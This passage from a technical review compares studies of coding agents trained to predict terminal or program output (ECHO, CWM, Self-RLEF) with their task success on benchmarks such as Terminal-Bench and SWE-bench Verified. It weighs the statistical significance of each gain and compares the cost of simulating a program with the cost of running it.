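Shrivastava and colleagues emphasize that ECHO roughly doubles the Terminal-Bench scores of the two models not trained on expert demonstrations, but the number of successes is small. The benchmark has 89 tasks with five attempts each, and the 8B model went from 12 successes to 23 out of 445 attempts. The researchers estimate a standard error of about 1.5 points for each score, which implies about 2.1 points for the difference between two scores. Only the 14B model's gain of 5.6 points is clearly larger than chance variation. The model that had already learned from about 15,000 expert demonstrations gained one success.

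On the similar tasks, ECHO without demonstrations matched GRPO with demonstrations. Predicting the terminal's output therefore seems to teach the model some of what demonstrations teach, such as what to expect from common commands. On Terminal-Bench, ECHO closed only half of the gap between GRPO with and without demonstrations, perhaps because these harder tasks also require a good plan.

#### Did the agents learn to predict?

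Shrivastava and colleagues measured how well each model predicted terminal output in 2,168 rollouts by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. On the similar tasks, the 8B model's average loss per token fell from 0.29 to 0.07, so the typical probability it gave to the correct next token rose from about 75% to 93%. On less familiar tasks, that probability rose from about 63% to 73%. The share of outputs a model would predict entirely correctly is much lower than these figures, since many tokens in terminal output are easy to guess from the ones before.

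GRPO alone hardly changed these probabilities but raised the 8B model's success on the similar tasks from 34.2% to 54.9%, so an agent can get much better at its tasks without getting better at predicting output.

Shrivastava and colleagues also continued training their best 8B agent for up to 100 steps with the prediction term alone, so that no test result influenced the weights. Success rose by 10.0 points, from about 11%, on tasks that involve writing Python scripts. It rose by 5.2 points on a second set of unfamiliar tasks and fell by 3.9 on a third. For these three sets, training used only rollouts in which every command was valid. The changes are also the best measured during each run, so they are somewhat optimistic. The researchers suspect that training worked well on Python scripts because an error message often shows what needs to change, whereas the third set depends more on files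 and settings that the output doesn't show.

### When better prediction doesn't help

The *CWM* report separates skill at prediction from skill at repair in an experiment. The team trained four 8-billion-parameter models on the same 6 trillion tokens, then on another trillion with different mixtures of data, each adding one kind of data to the previous mixture. After fine-tuning the models, the team tested them on SWE-bench Verified.

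| Training data | CRUXEval, output prediction | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| General data | 45.4% | 14.6% |
| + code changes from GitHub | 44.6% | 18.6% |
| + Python execution traces | 73.9% | 18.4% |
| + agents' work in containers | 74.5% | 22.1% |

The traces raised the output prediction score by 29.3 points but changed the repository repair result by only one task in 500. By Wang's rule of thumb, the standard error on SWE-bench is about 1.8 points, so the traces could still have had a real effect on repair of up to about three points in either direction, but not one in proportion to the gain in prediction.

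Maimon and colleagues found the same pattern on contest problems. Adding their prose traces to the fine-tuning data of Qwen2.5-7B raised its CRUXEval score by 27 points, but its LiveCodeBench score was 41.3% with the traces and 41.4% without them. Contest scores improved only with further training and a procedure that uses the predictions. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* cites the 8B experiment as a reason to measure prediction separately from an agent's overall performance.

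ECHO also trains prediction, and its agents did improve. One difference is that its models predict file listings, error messages and test reports, which an agent has to interpret constantly, rather than Python traces, which record how variables change inside short functions. An agent on SWE-bench can run a function to get the result, so the ability to trace it without running it adds little. Predicting a command's likely output can help the agent decide which command to run.

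ECHO's targets also come from the agent's own commands and change as the agent does. The CWM models were trained on traces of programs that others had written. This training came before fine-tuning, and no reinforcement learning followed to connect tracing to the task. Any of these differences could explain the results. The benchmarks also differ, since Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test on SWE-bench Verified.

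The last row of the CWM table gives some evidence that the kind of prediction matters. It adds 3 million records of agents fixing bugs in containers, from which the model learns to predict both the agents' commands and the containers' outputs. The SWE-bench score rose by 3.7 points, about twice the standard error. But these records also show the model how to fix bugs, so the gain may come from imitating the commands. The Qwen team's agent provides clearer evidence, as it gained 3.4 points on the same benchmark after learning to predict environments. Training the 8B model on the same records with and without the outputs in the loss would show how much the prediction contributes.

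### Simulating a test and running it

None of these studies timed a test run and its simulation on the same program, but they report enough for a rough comparison.

When CWM predicted the outputs of CRUXEval's short functions by reasoning, it used 1,164 tokens on average and was right 94.3% of the time. With a structured trace, it used 497 tokens and was right 87.7% of the time. The execution service used to train CWM runs tens of thousands of code snippets per second. Simulating 10,000 short functions per second by reasoning would require generating more than 11 million tokens per second.

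Contest programs are longer than CRUXEval's, and Self-RLEF simulates every public test again after each revision. Two public tests and three programs require six simulations, or about 7,000 tokens even at CRUXEval's average. The real number is probably much higher, but Maimon and colleagues don't report it. The benchmark of longer programs allowed each model up to an hour per prediction with reasoning on, while a contest site typically stops a running program after a few seconds.

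Long runs can exceed the model's context. In CWM's structured traces of CRUXEval functions, each step takes about 23 tokens, half for the variables and half for the line of code, so the model's context of 131,072 tokens has room for about 5,700 steps. Python executes that many within milliseconds. Rahmani counts traces that run out of tokens separately from wrong predictions. Reasoning in prose avoids this problem by summarizing loops, but the model then has to work out each loop's result without stepping through it.

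Running a contest program takes far less compute than simulating it. For repositories, however, much of the work is setting up the environment, and each command after that adds little. A simulator therefore saves the most if it makes the environment unnecessary.

Neither RSI-Anything's predictor nor ECHO does this, since both need a working environment. ECHO can reduce the number of rollouts. With it, the 8B agent reached GRPO's best overall score on the three development sets after 240 steps instead of 460, though the 14B agent needed 380 steps with or without it. A predictor that chooses which programs to run saves the running time of those it rejects, which is almost nothing for contest programs. For a machine-learning job that takes nine hours, running only one of four candidates saves up to 27 hours of computing, if the predictor picks a good one.
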